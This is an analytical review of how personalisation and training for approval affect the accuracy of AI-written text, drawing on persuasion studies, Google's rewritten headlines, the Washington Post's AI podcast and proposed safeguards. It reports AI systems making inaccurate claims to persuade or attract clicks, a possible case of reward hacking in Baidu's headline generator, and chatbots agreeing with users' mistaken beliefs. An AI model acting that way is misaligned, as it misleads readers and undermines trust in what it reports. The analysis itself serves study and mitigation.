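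Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims. The most persuasive of eight prompts was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 for other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model that has to keep producing facts presumably runs out of ones it can state reliably. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These conversations also contained four times as many claims, so each included roughly seven inaccurate ones, compared with about one on average.

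This explanation accounts for the effect of the prompts better than the effect of the reward model. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to Llama's total. By the study's estimate, each extra claim goes with about 0.3 points of persuasion. The added claims would therefore account for about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32-point effect, so most of that effect must have come from something else.

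If false claims are mainly a by-product, a developer could remove many of them without losing much persuasive power. At Baidu, however, dropping the faithfulness term raised predicted clicks. Text length may explain the difference. A chatbot has room to add another fact, but in a ten-word headline it is easier to create excitement by changing the fact already there. Another possible explanation is reward hacking, as Chen and colleagues suggested.

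### Do these results apply to text written to please?

A single language model played all of El and Zou's characters, who include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. To see whether real people would agree, the researchers showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulated result, but it covers only sales and doesn't show that people preferred the dishonest descriptions. Real customers also find out what they have bought. El and Zou note that people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might make a model less likely to produce them.

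Hackenburg and colleagues' models also had to change people's minds, while a headline generator or a flattering chatbot usually appeals to what the person already likes or believes. Personal information could easily matter more for appeal than for persuasion. A participant's party and age may add little to an argument about housing policy, but a headline generator can use a reader's click history to choose which name to feature.

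Even for persuasion, other studies disagree about how much personal data helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and notes that most of the research concerns public policy in the United States and Britain. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human debaters without it. Because that comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4, it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals fitted to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both.

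The accuracy ratings are better than El and Zou's check on numbers, but they have limits too. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their average scores correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. All the messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to cover the range of accuracy evenly. Correlations are usually higher on such a sample than on ordinary conversations, most of which are fairly accurate. The search tool may also fail more often to confirm obscure claims, which a model pushed to supply facts is more likely to make. Rating errors would then differ between models, and they would not cancel out in comparisons as they largely would if the error rate were the same for all.

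### How much of the cost does each factor explain?

Neutral information about the reader has a small effect on its own. It lowered the accuracy of good recent chatbots by at most a few percentage points, and in Cai and colleagues' headlines, choosing a phrase to suit the reader raised or lowered the FactCC score by about two points. Training for approval has a much wider range of effects. It made Llama's social media posts more faithful, but lowered Llama's score in political conversations by about two points. It lowered the entailment score of Baidu's generator by 33 points when nothing in the reward protected the facts. The reward therefore seems to explain more of the serious losses than the personal data does, although the figures come from different tasks and measures of accuracy.

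Stored misconceptions are the main exception, and in those cases the effects of personalisation and training for approval are difficult to separate. A chatbot can't agree with a mistaken belief it has no record of. But developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which may already have taught them to agree with people. Most of the models that Kelley and Riedl tested became less accurate when the user stated a wrong belief, even without a description of the user. Experiments that add personal data to such models therefore don't measure the effect of personal data alone.

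Some developers may combine personalisation and training for approval more closely by training a model on one person's approval. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data to models that had the user's information only in the prompt. To find out how this affects accuracy, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a reward for approval, and test each version with and without the reader's data. Hackenburg and colleagues have already run all four combinations for political persuasion and rated the claims. Their replication materials are public, so researchers may be able to calculate the missing accuracy figures without a new experiment.

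## What happens when inaccurate but appealing texts reach readers?

Baidu and Meta tested their generators on large numbers of people, but they reported clicks, not how many of the texts were wrong. More is known about the errors in two news products that made headlines in December 2025, because journalists could compare the machine-written versions with their own articles. Both products personalise the news in some way, but personalisation probably didn't cause most of the mistakes.

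### Google's headlines in Discover

Google Discover is a stream of articles and videos in the Google app. Engadget's *Google adds AI-generated summaries to Discover* calls it personalised because Google selects items to suit each user's interests. On 2 December 2025, Sean Hollister of the technology site The Verge reported in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* that some users were seeing AI-written headlines there instead of the publishers' own. Most were about four words long. The table shows four of these AI-written headlines, which Hollister, The Decoder and 9to5Google reported.

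| Publisher's headline (partly paraphrased) | Google's headline | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Valve's new Steam Machine resembles a games console, but "don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | False, since Valve had not announced a price |
| "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | False, since the article said only that the faster charger makes little difference |
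| One AMD graphics card outsells Nvidia's entire RTX 50 series at a German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | True of one shop, but reads like a claim about the whole market |
| A teenager's prize-winning origami can support "10,000 times its own weight" | "Origami model wins prize" | None, though it is much duller |

Both false headlines replaced ones that depended on the word "don't", which Google's system dropped when it cut them to a few words. FactCC's training examples include sentences with a "not" added or removed, so an automatic check might have caught errors like these. Other headlines were misleading because they lacked context. The headline of a PC Gamer article about the video game Baldur's Gate 3 became "BG3 players exploit children", which anyone who doesn't recognise the abbreviation could take to be about real children.

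Google at first described the headlines as a small experiment with the feed's design for a subset of users, according to Android Authority. In January 2026, the company called them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", Hollister reported in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. Hollister was still seeing many misleading headlines.

Google's statement to The Verge gave no satisfaction figure and did not explain how the company had measured satisfaction. It also described the whole feature, which includes a summary, a picture and links to related stories, so users may have liked the rest of it despite the headlines. Even a good satisfaction score for the headlines alone would be weak evidence of their accuracy. Readers can find out that a headline such as "Qi2 slows older Pixels" is wrong only by opening the article, so those who scroll past it have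 no reason to be dissatisfied.

In the same statement, Google argued that the headlines sum up a topic covered by several sites and are not rewrites of any one article's headline. This affects how to judge faithfulness, because a headline that the first article on the card doesn't support could be supported by another. The argument doesn't apply to the Steam Machine headline, since no site could have reported a price that Valve hadn't announced. The presentation also made the headlines look like the publishers' work. 9to5Google points out that the notice about AI mistakes appeared only after the user tapped "See more".

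Publishers were especially annoyed because Google has rules against this kind of headline. PC Gamer explains that a site risks a lower ranking if it headlines an article "release date revealed" without giving the date. The Decoder notes that Google's Discover guidelines also reject clickbait.

The case shows that a company can report satisfied users while its headlines contain plain errors, but not that personalisation caused those errors. Google personalises the choice of stories in Discover, but the reports don't show two readers getting different headlines for the same story. Severe shortening is a simpler explanation for most of the examples. There is also no estimate of how common the errors were, because journalists published the worst headlines they found.

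### Titles that match a search

In March 2026, The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* reported that its staff had found headlines they never wrote in ordinary search results, with no sign that Google had changed them. The blogger Gruber (2026) quotes one example, in which a Verge journalist had tried an AI tool advertised as a way to "cheat on everything". The original headline said that "it didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened this to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", again losing a negative, and The Verge thought the result sounded almost like an endorsement.

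Google's spokespeople called its test of rewritten headlines in search results small and narrow, and said the company had not approved it for a fuller launch, according to TechRepublic's *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines*. They would not tell The Verge how small the test was. Shopifreaks' *Google tests AI-generated headlines in search results* (2026) says the test used generative AI, but that Google said any eventual launch would not.

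The stated aim was a title that would be useful and relevant to the user's query. This is closer to personalised text than the Discover headlines are, because a query shows what one reader wants at that moment. It could also produce the same problem as P_C, the score for resemblance to past clicks. If somebody searches for the tool by name, a title containing little more than that name matches the query very well but leaves out the reviewer's conclusion that the tool was no help. The title isn't false, so a faithfulness checker would probably pass it.

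Google has since moved towards showing more AI-written text in Discover. In September 2026 it was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI-written overview instead of the publisher's page (Sharma, *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, 2026). In October, Southern found job advertisements for teams to generate and recommend such content (*Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, 2026). It is unclear whether the headlines from the previous winter still appear in the same form, or whether the test in Search led to a launch.

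Southern's *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (2026) describes an internal Google roadmap for a feed that could tell people about events even when nobody has written about them. That would make errors harder to find. The Verge could show that Google's headlines were wrong because each one sat above an article. Without an article, there may be no single source to compare the text with, and readers would have to check independently whether it was true.

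Google seems well aware of the risk when other companies publish AI-written text. It now advises websites to fact-check such text, including the titles, by hand before publication, as Southern reported in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (2026).

### The Washington Post's personal podcast

The *Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app on 10 December 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the app picks about four top stories based on what the user has read and listened to and which topics they follow. Two AI-voiced hosts chat about each story for less than two minutes. Users can choose the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes.

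The *Post* did include a check on accuracy. Its head of product, Bailey Kattleman, said that one language model turns an article into a short script and a second vets the script (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). During development, the product team also scored episodes on factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging they were.

Mistakes still got through. *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) describes several, based on accounts from four people at the paper less than 48 hours after the launch. Some were only mispronunciations. In more serious cases, the podcast invented or misattributed quotations, or presented a source's opinion as the position of the *Post*. This last error keeps most of the facts but changes who is responsible for them. *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’* (Darcy,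 2025) reports that journalists protested in the newsroom's internal chat and that the head of standards called the errors frustrating.

Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that the company's staff had already assessed the scripts in three rounds, marking each script as publishable or not. Between 68% and 84% failed. The reviewers concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much without adding risk, but the product team recommended a release anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

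These failure rates are very high, but they are not the share of scripts with false statements. The testers had instructions to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and a script could presumably fall short of the paper's standards without getting a fact wrong. It also matters what counted as a script. If it was a whole episode of four stories, and a problem in any one of them was enough to fail it, the rate for single stories would be lower:

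share of episodes that fail = 1 − (1 − share of stories that fail)⁴

If problems occur independently, a failure rate of 25% per story would be enough for 68% of episodes to fail, and 37% per story would be enough for 84%. These per-story rates would still be unacceptable for a newspaper, but they are less than half the per-episode rates in the review.

Personalisation probably wasn't the direct cause of these errors either. The listener's history influenced which stories the app chose, but nothing in the reports suggests that it influenced what the hosts said about them. The conversational format may have done more harm, because the two hosts are supposed to react to the news, and a straight news report doesn't supply opinions for them.

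However, personalisation can make errors harder to catch. If the app chooses four stories from a pool of 20, there are 4,845 possible selections, even before counting different hosts and lengths. No editor could listen to them all. If the *Post* used one fixed script per story, an editor could check the 20 scripts before the app combined them. This would not be possible if the system rewrote each script for its listener.

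The paper defended the release as a normal stage of development. A spokesperson told Tani that the podcast was in beta and that products launch fully "only if they prove to be successful for the customer". Kattleman had told Digiday that the paper would judge success partly by how often listeners returned and how much they engaged. These measures track appeal, and a listener who doesn't know that a quotation is invented may well keep returning.

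The app advised people to check what they heard against the original articles, which is not very practical for a product that Kattleman said was partly for listeners on the go. The newsroom's union objected more generally, pointing out that the *Post* issues corrections for errors in its articles and asking why it should support technology held to a lower standard. The paper kept the podcast going despite the criticism, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. It was still experimenting with the format in May 2026, when its chief technology officer discussed it on Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

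### Do readers notice, and do they mind?

Neither company has published evidence of how the errors affected its audience. Experiments can partly fill that gap by showing people accurate and misleading versions of the same headline. In *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, Rony (2025) did this with 399 Americans recruited online.

The experiment used nine misleading headlines, mostly on health, lifestyle and science, and a corrected version of each. There were three kinds of correction:

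- Removing emotional words. "Bloody secret revealed: Blood of unborn cows used to create lab-grown meat" lost its first three words.
- Adding context. "Sleeping with the light on may be harmful to you" became a headline about sleeping with "moderate light on".
- Adding uncertainty. A headline about a radio signal from an alien planet gained the words "pending confirmation".

Each participant was in one of six groups and saw three headlines, all with the same kind of fault or all with the same kind of correction. They rated how credible the headlines were and how likely they were to read, share or ignore the articles. Rony combined the ratings into two indexes, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Participants also answered one question about what each headline meant. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the misleading headlines and the second is for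 the corrected ones.

| Correction | Credibility | Correct interpretations (out of 3) | Interest in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing emotional words | −1.17 → 0.28 | 0.81 → 1.82 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Adding context | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.88 → 1.97 | −0.10 → −0.11 |
| Adding uncertainty | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 2.03 | −0.14 → 0.15 |

Removing emotional words raised credibility by 1.45 points, or about 1.8 within-group standard deviations. This is a very large effect for such a small edit, but it rests on only three pairs of headlines. The other two corrections made no significant difference. Adding uncertainty seems to have raised credibility by 0.29, but the gap shrinks to about 0.05 after Rony's adjustment for differences between the groups, such as how carefully people said they check the news.

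All three corrections helped people understand the headlines. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from about 27% to 65%. But Rony designed the questions to distinguish between the two versions, and tried them out on 20 people first. When a pair didn't produce a large enough gap, Rony reworded it. The experiment was therefore bound to find some improvement, and we can learn little from its size about misleading headlines in general.

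The published analysis of these answers is also inconsistent. The averages in the table show gains of 1.0 to 1.25 points, but the regression implies a gain of almost 3 points for adding uncertainty, which is impossible to reconcile with group averages of 0.78 and 2.03. The dissertation's discussion describes that gain as more than two points. The averages seem more reliable, and they give little reason to think that any one correction improved understanding much more than the others.

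Most worryingly, the first two columns of figures show that people usually misunderstood headlines that lacked context or uncertainty, but found them about as credible as the corrected versions. Only emotional wording made them suspicious. "Steam Machine price revealed", one of the errors in Discover, has no emotional wording, and neither does the false headline about Tiger Woods. Readers are unlikely to become suspicious of such calm, plausible headlines unless they open the article or already know the subject.

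### Does accuracy cost readers?

Rony concludes that publishers can correct misleading headlines without losing readers' interest, which challenges the idea that accuracy and appeal conflict. None of the corrections significantly reduced interest, not even removing emotional words, which Rony had expected to reduce it. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of interest that would matter to a publisher.

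For the emotional headlines, the difference in interest was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.3 standard deviations. Companies compete over differences much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. Meta's advertising model, for example, raised the click-through rate only from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a change too small for an experiment with some 65 people per group to detect. Participants also reported what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they do when scrolling through the news.

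Rony did include a more realistic test, in which participants chose which of four headlines they would click on. The correction again made no significant difference. But the other three headlines had the same style as the one being tested, so the test can't show whether emotional headlines win clicks from plainer ones, which is the advantage sensational headlines are supposed to have.

The dissertation also suggests that removing emotional words may have made people slightly more likely to choose a headline (p = 0.056). This result comes from comparing the corrected emotional headlines with different headlines that were corrected by adding context. Because the topics differed, the result may only reflect that people would rather read about lab-grown meat than about sleeping with the light on.

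In the Baidu experiment, by contrast, removing the faithfulness term raised predicted clicks. The two results are compatible, because Rony edited a few existing headlines by a word or two, whereas Baidu's generator searched for the wording its click model scored highest. Ordinary misleading headlines may gain little from being misleading, but a system trained hard enough on clicks could still find false headlines that attract more readers, or at least that its click model predicts will do so.

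### Trust in the publisher

Rony measured whether people understood individual headlines and how credible they found them. Publishers worry more about a lasting loss of trust, for which the evidence is much weaker. In comments quoted by Search Engine Journal, Louisa Frahm, who is responsible for search traffic at the sports network ESPN, predicted that headlines misrepresenting the facts will compromise "long-term audience trust". Yang and colleagues gave a similar warning about personalised headlines. Both predictions are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement.

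An incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes a stronger claim. Its entry *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026) states that the rewritten titles in Search directly led to harm by spreading misinformation. But an AI system wrote the entry, which carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The complaints it cites from publishers and journalists establish that some titles were misleading, but not how many people believed them or what they did as a result.

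The closest thing to direct evidence on trust comes from Rony and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular news readers. Several described frustration, and some said they leave the page or avoid similar headlines in future. One thought they would read less from a source that misled them, but would probably forget after a while and go back. These are self-reports from a very small group, but they suggest that the damage to trust may fade if the errors are occasional.

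When a platform rewrites a headline, readers may also blame the wrong company. PC Gamer asked its readers not to hold it responsible for Google's headlines, a reasonable request if users assume the publisher wrote them. CJR (2026) quotes Shelby Blackley, who manages search traffic for the sports site The Athletic, saying it feels as if publishers are losing all control. If trust falls, the publisher could therefore suffer much of the harm from an error it didn't make and can't correct, while the platform's satisfaction score might not change.

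There is also little direct evidence on what people remember. Rony's participants answered questions straight after seeing the headlines, so the experiment doesn't show whether a false impression lasts. Rony cites earlier research in which cautious wording led people to remember established facts as speculation, so adding uncertainty to a headline could mislead readers if the facts are firm. Rony also cites work on Covid-19 which found that misleading headlines spread more widely than stories flagged as false and contributed to scepticism about vaccines. People wrote those headlines for a general audience, so that work didn't test personalised generated text.

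None of these studies tests personalised text, and it isn't obvious whether a reader's interest in a subject makes errors more or less harmful. A golf fan might be quicker than other readers to notice that a headline has confused Woods with Rose. But people know much less about most of the subjects they follow than a golf fan knows about golf, and they are more likely to read and repeat a headline about something that interests them. Researchers could test this by giving people a personalised feed for a few weeks, with errors in some of the headlines about each person's favourite subjects and in some of the others, and then measuring what they remember and how far they trust each publisher. They would need to correct the errors afterwards.

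## Can a text be both personal and accurate?

Single examples show that a text can be both personal and accurate. Cai and colleagues illustrate their headline system with an article about Angelo Vivolo, who has run a restaurant on Manhattan's Upper East Side for 38 years and served Pope Francis's meals during the pope's visit to New York. The general headline is "The Pope Francis' New York Visit". A reader who follows Upper East Side news gets "An Upper East Side Restaurant Owner Serves the Holy Father", which is true, suits the reader and describes the article better.

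It is hard to make text both personal and accurate reliably, because the same kind of reader data that helps a model recommend a restaurant to one person can lead it to replace Justin Rose with Tiger Woods for another. Most of the proposed methods limit what the reader's data can influence, and they differ mainly in when they apply the limit. Some clean up the data before writing starts, while others use it only after the facts are settled.

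### Using only the clicks that matter

The early PENS models computed one user embedding for each reader and used it for every article. FPG, the system in *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, computes a new one for each article:

1. It turns each headline the reader has clicked on into a vector, *e*.
2. It compares the article with these vectors and gives each click a weight, *α*, which is larger for clicks that resemble the article. The weights add up to one.
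3. It mixes information from the heavily weighted clicks into its representation of the article, so that passages touching on the reader's interests stand out.
4. It uses the same weights to build the user embedding: *u* = *α*₁*e*₁ + *α*₂*e*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*e*ₙ
5. It puts *u* in place of the marker that normally opens a headline, so the decoder can draw on it at every word.

Suppose a reader has clicked on a golf story, a recipe and a tax story, and their raw relevance scores for a new golf article are 3, 1 and 1. The golf story gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each, so the recipe is unlikely to affect the headline much. But if all three were equally irrelevant, each would still get a third of the weight, so the weighting works best for readers with varied interests, at least one of which fits the article.

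The weighting also can't prevent the Woods error by itself. Clicks on Woods are highly relevant to an article that compares Rose with Woods, so the weighting gives them more influence. FPG relies on its last stage of training to deal with such mistakes.

| Stage | What the system learns | Training examples | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To write headlines in general, starting from BART | 99,598 | 5 | 0.00003 |
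| 2 | To use click histories, with the generator frozen | 38,134 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | To write headlines from article and clicks together | 38,134 | 9 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | To prefer correct headlines to corrupted ones | 6,346 | 1 | 0.0000001 |

In the fourth stage, each example contains a correct headline and a version with an error inserted by rule. Training minimises the average of:

loss = −log P(correct headline) − log(1 − P(corrupted headline))

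The first term falls as the correct headline becomes more likely, and the second falls as the corrupted one becomes less likely. If the correct headline has a probability of 0.5 and the corrupted one 0.2, the loss is 0.92. Cutting the corrupted headline's probability to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.80.

Real headlines have much lower probabilities than these. If each of ten words has a probability of 0.5, the whole headline has a probability of about 0.001. The second term is then almost zero, and its push away from the corrupted headline is about a thousandth as strong as the first term's push towards the correct one. Applying the formula word by word would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify which version it uses. The stage also makes only one pass over 6,346 examples, at a learning rate 300 times lower than in the stage before.

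It may still have helped, but the paper does not test either the relevance weighting or the contrastive training on its own. The three versions of FPG it compares differ only in how they encode the clicked headlines, and their FactCC scores are within 0.1 points of each other. FPG's small lead over BART on FactCC could therefore come from either safeguard, or from differences in the rest of the training. The tradeoff is that FPG's headlines lose most of the resemblance to past clicks that the PENS models' headlines had, though this may not matter much.

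### Discounting accidental clicks and breaking news

FPG treats every click as genuine. Liu and Lian's system, PHG-DIF, is designed to remove the misleading ones first. It labels the 0.1% of articles with the highest click-through rates as breaking news and sets the reader's time on them to zero, on the grounds that people click on such stories whatever their tastes. It then uses the time spent on the remaining articles to build three profiles, one from the last 30 clicks, one from the past week, and one from articles the reader spent longer than average on. Another part of the network sets the weight of each profile.

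The system scales the times within each profile to run from 0 to 1. If the longest visit lasted 300 seconds, a visit of 6 seconds counts for 0.02 and one of 60 seconds for 0.2, so a misclick has almost no effect. But time is a rough measure of interest. A page left open for 40 minutes looks like a strong interest, while someone who checks the football scores for 20 seconds every day appears to have almost no interest in football.

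Both kinds of filtering seem to improve the headlines. BARTScore fell from 65.6 to 63.9 when Liu and Lian left breaking news in the histories, and to 62.8 when they removed the long-term profile. But BARTScore is a general measure of quality, so these results don't show how many factual errors the filters prevent.

PHG-DIF also tries to personalise less when the new article is itself breaking news. A classifier estimates the probability, *α*, that it is, and the estimate enters the formula that sets the balance between composing and copying:

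*λ* = σ(*W*[*c*; *s*; *αe*ᵤ] + *b*)

Here *λ* is the share given to composing, *c* summarises the relevant part of the article, *s* is the decoder's state and *e*ᵤ is the user embedding. Training sets *W* and *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Liu and Lian say the system copies more from the article when *α* is near 1 and tailors the headline to the reader when *α* is near 0. The printed formula seems to do the opposite with the user embedding. It multiplies the embedding by *α*, so the reader's interests enter at 90% strength when the story is almost certainly breaking news and at 10% when it almost certainly isn't. The printed training procedure also uses this product to set the decoder's starting state. The network could still learn to copy more when the user signal is strong, so breaking news might still get plain headlines. But an ordinary story with an *α*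 of 0 would get no personalisation through either route. This may be a misprint, since multiplying by 1 − *α* would match the explanation.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. Switching off the classifier lowered the average BARTScore by about 0.5. If only one test article in a thousand were breaking news, each affected headline would have to lose nearly 500 points to produce that drop. Either the classifier treats many ordinary stories as partly breaking news, or the test contains an unusual number of popular ones.

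If the gate works as described, it removes personalisation from the biggest stories, which may be the ones that interest a fan most. The method also needs data on reading times, and Liu and Lian acknowledge that it may fail for new readers and others with few clicks.

### Letting the reader's interests choose the subject

Cai and colleagues let the reader influence only the selector's choice of a signature phrase. The candidate phrases come from a BART model trained on 279,000 news articles with phrases chosen by editors.

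The generator is never given the history, which is a much stricter limit than FPG's. If the chosen phrase is in the article, the history can't introduce a name that isn't in the article, such as Melania Trump's.

The selector was trained on artificial readers, each with one known interest. It learned to score a reader's own phrase above those of other readers in the same batch. On the Newsroom collection, the best version ranked the right phrase first 40% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice, and put it in the top three 68% of the time. Even when the selector picks a different phrase, the headline can still be good. For a reader interested in Star Wars, for example, it chose "The Force Awakens", and the generator wrote "Star Wars Episode 7 to be called Star Wars: The Force Awakens".

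This method does not control emphasis, so the phrase that suits the reader may be a minor detail, as in the headline about the Shanghai index. One remedy would be to choose only among phrases that are important to the article and show the ordinary headline when none of them suits the reader. Fewer headlines would be personalised, but the personalised ones would be less likely to mislead.

Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026), in *Rank, Don't Generate*, take the same idea further for recommendation explanations. In their approach, the reader's data chooses among finished statements and no model writes a new text for the customer:

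1. A language model extracts short statements from customers' reviews, such as "the product is easy to use", and labels each as positive, negative or neutral.
2. A second model removes statements that say nothing useful about the product, combine several opinions or repeat one another.
3. A program groups paraphrases and keeps one statement from each group.
4. A ranking model orders the statements for a particular customer, and the shop shows the first few.

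The paper describes this as "eliminating hallucination by construction", which is too strong. The guarantee requires at least that the statements come from reviews of the product being described. Kabongo and colleagues also test rankers that can choose from every statement in a category, and these could attach a true remark about one toy to a different one.

Errors can also enter before the ranking starts. The paper reports a case in which the statements extracted from one review described a product as a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle and as suitable for children aged 3 to 5. The second model mainly checks a statement's form, so it can pass a well-formed statement that the review contradicts. Grouping can also blur the facts. In one group, "the product breaks after some use" represents both "the product broke as soon as it is used" and "the product fell apart after a few months of use", which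 hides a difference that a buyer would want to know about.

These errors are at least easier to find than errors in explanations written anew for each customer, which would each need their own check. After grouping, a toy has about 57 statements on average, and a seller could check them once before any customer saw them.

The method also separates accuracy from personal fit, which the earlier tests of generated explanations mixed together. The table gives the percentage of the top five statements that matched what the customer wrote about the product. All the candidate statements came from reviews of that product, so a statement that doesn't match may still be true.

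| Ranking method | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.4 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Most common statements overall | 10.6 | 14.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Statements this customer makes most often | 17.8 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| ExpGCN, a trained neural network | 11.2 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 |

Counting what a customer has said before did at least as well as the neural network, and much better for toys. Part of that success may come from customers repeating themselves. The statements include "the product is a toy", which doesn't help explain a recommendation, but someone who has often written something like it will probably do so again.

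The shop loses the fluency of a written paragraph and can still mislead customers by what it selects. A ranker trained on sales could learn to show that a toy is good for preschoolers and leave out that it breaks after some use. Both statements would be faithful to the reviews, but the customer would get a false impression.

### Answering first and adapting afterwards

A chatbot usually can't choose from a fixed list of statements, because users can ask it anything. Okite and colleagues propose an alternative, Pref-Aligner, which uses the same model twice. The model first answers the question without seeing the user's preferences. It then receives the question, its answer and the preferences in a second prompt, with instructions to adjust the answer without solving the question again. If no preference is relevant, it is instructed to return the answer unchanged.

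The method first answers the question and then edits the answer to suit the reader. It assumes that editing a good answer is easier than getting the facts and the presentation right at once. If someone likes short explanations, the second step can cut a worked solution down to its result after the reasoning is complete. On PERG's multiple-choice questions, the method reduced the robustness error, which counts both wrong answers and ignored preferences.

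| Model | Preference in the prompt | Pref-Aligner | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9 | 18.1 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 6.5 | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1 | 18.9 | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 6.8 | 46% |

Okite and colleagues also give the breakage rate for the 70B model, which counts only the wrong answers. It fell from 5.6% to 1.1% with a relevant preference, and from 5.5% to 1.2% with irrelevant ones.

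Pref-Aligner made this model more reliable on facts but slightly worse at following preferences. With Pref-Aligner, 6.5% of answers were wrong or ignored the preference, and only 1.1% were wrong, so at least 5.4% must have ignored the preference. When the preference was in the original prompt instead, 4.4% ignored it.

Overall accuracy did not necessarily improve, however. The ordinary method had left the 70B model with a net loss of only about 0.9% of its correct answers, because it also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Pref-Aligner instructs the model not to answer again, so it probably prevents most of those lucky changes along with the harmful ones. If it prevented all the lucky changes, the net loss would be 1.1%. For a strong model, the benefit may be consistency, since a user would get the same answer in any style. Accuracy could improve more in weaker models, which lose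 more correct answers than they gain.

Multiple-choice questions suit the method because an edit can change every sentence of an explanation without changing the chosen option. Long medical or legal answers are riskier to edit, since shortening them could remove an important exception. Using the model twice also takes longer and costs more.

### Removing the user's history inside the model

Pref-Aligner works when the first answer doesn't need the user's data. But a chatbot with a memory also gets questions that can't be answered without that data, such as "What did I say my sister was allergic to?" Sun and colleagues developed FPPS (Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering), which is designed to detect, for each question, whether the user's history is helping or doing harm. They also developed PFQABench, a test made up of factual and personal questions.

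FPPS works at one layer of the language model, chosen because the history changes the probability of the right answer most there. A small detector reads the hidden state *h* at this layer and estimates the risk, *p*, that the history is distorting a fact:

*p* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

Sun and colleagues tried three ways of using this estimate:

- **Hard (FPPS-H):** if *p* is at or above a threshold *τ*, replace *h* with *h* − *v*. Otherwise leave it alone.
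- **Soft (FPPS-S):** always replace *h* with *h* + *γ*(*p* − 0.5)*s*.
- **Mixed (FPPS-M):** use the hard correction at or above the threshold and the soft one below it.

The vector *v* is the whole shift the history caused, so subtracting it restores the state the model would have had without the history. The vector *s* points from the average state for personal questions towards the average state for factual ones, and *γ* controls how far the state moves along *s*. With *γ* at 3, the value used for Llama, an estimate of 0.9 moves the state by 1.2*s* towards the factual side, while an estimate of 0.2 moves it by 0.9*s* the other way, towards greater use of the history.

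The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with PAG, the method that adds a summary of the user.

| Version | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.2% | 47.2% |
| Soft | 20.8% | 48.4% |
| Hard | 80.8% | 37.6% |
| Mixed | 75.2% | 46.4% |

The hard version gains 63.6 points on factual questions but loses 9.6 on personal ones, which is about a fifth of the personal questions the model had got right. The mixed version gains 58.0 points on factual questions and loses only 0.8 on personal ones. The gains would probably be much smaller in ordinary use, because the test's questions and prompts make errors unusually likely.

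The mixed version may also have done better simply because its threshold was higher. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 for the hard version and 0.5 for the mixed one, so the hard version removed the history at lower levels of estimated risk. At the same threshold, the two versions would treat every flagged question identically, so testing the hard version at 0.5 would show whether the soft push adds anything.

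The closest experiment replaced *s* with a random vector, and the average of the two scores fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. But shifting a hidden state in a random direction can do damage, so this doesn't show that using *s* is better than leaving the state unchanged. The detector clearly matters, because with random guesses in its place the average was 17.2%, well below the 32.2% with no correction.

PFQABench contains questions that need the user's history and questions that don't, but many real questions need both personal and general knowledge. Someone who has told a chatbot about a kidney condition might ask whether a painkiller is safe. A detector that classified this as a factual question would remove the detail that makes the usual answer dangerous. Anyone who wanted to use FPPS for health advice would first need to test it on questions like this.

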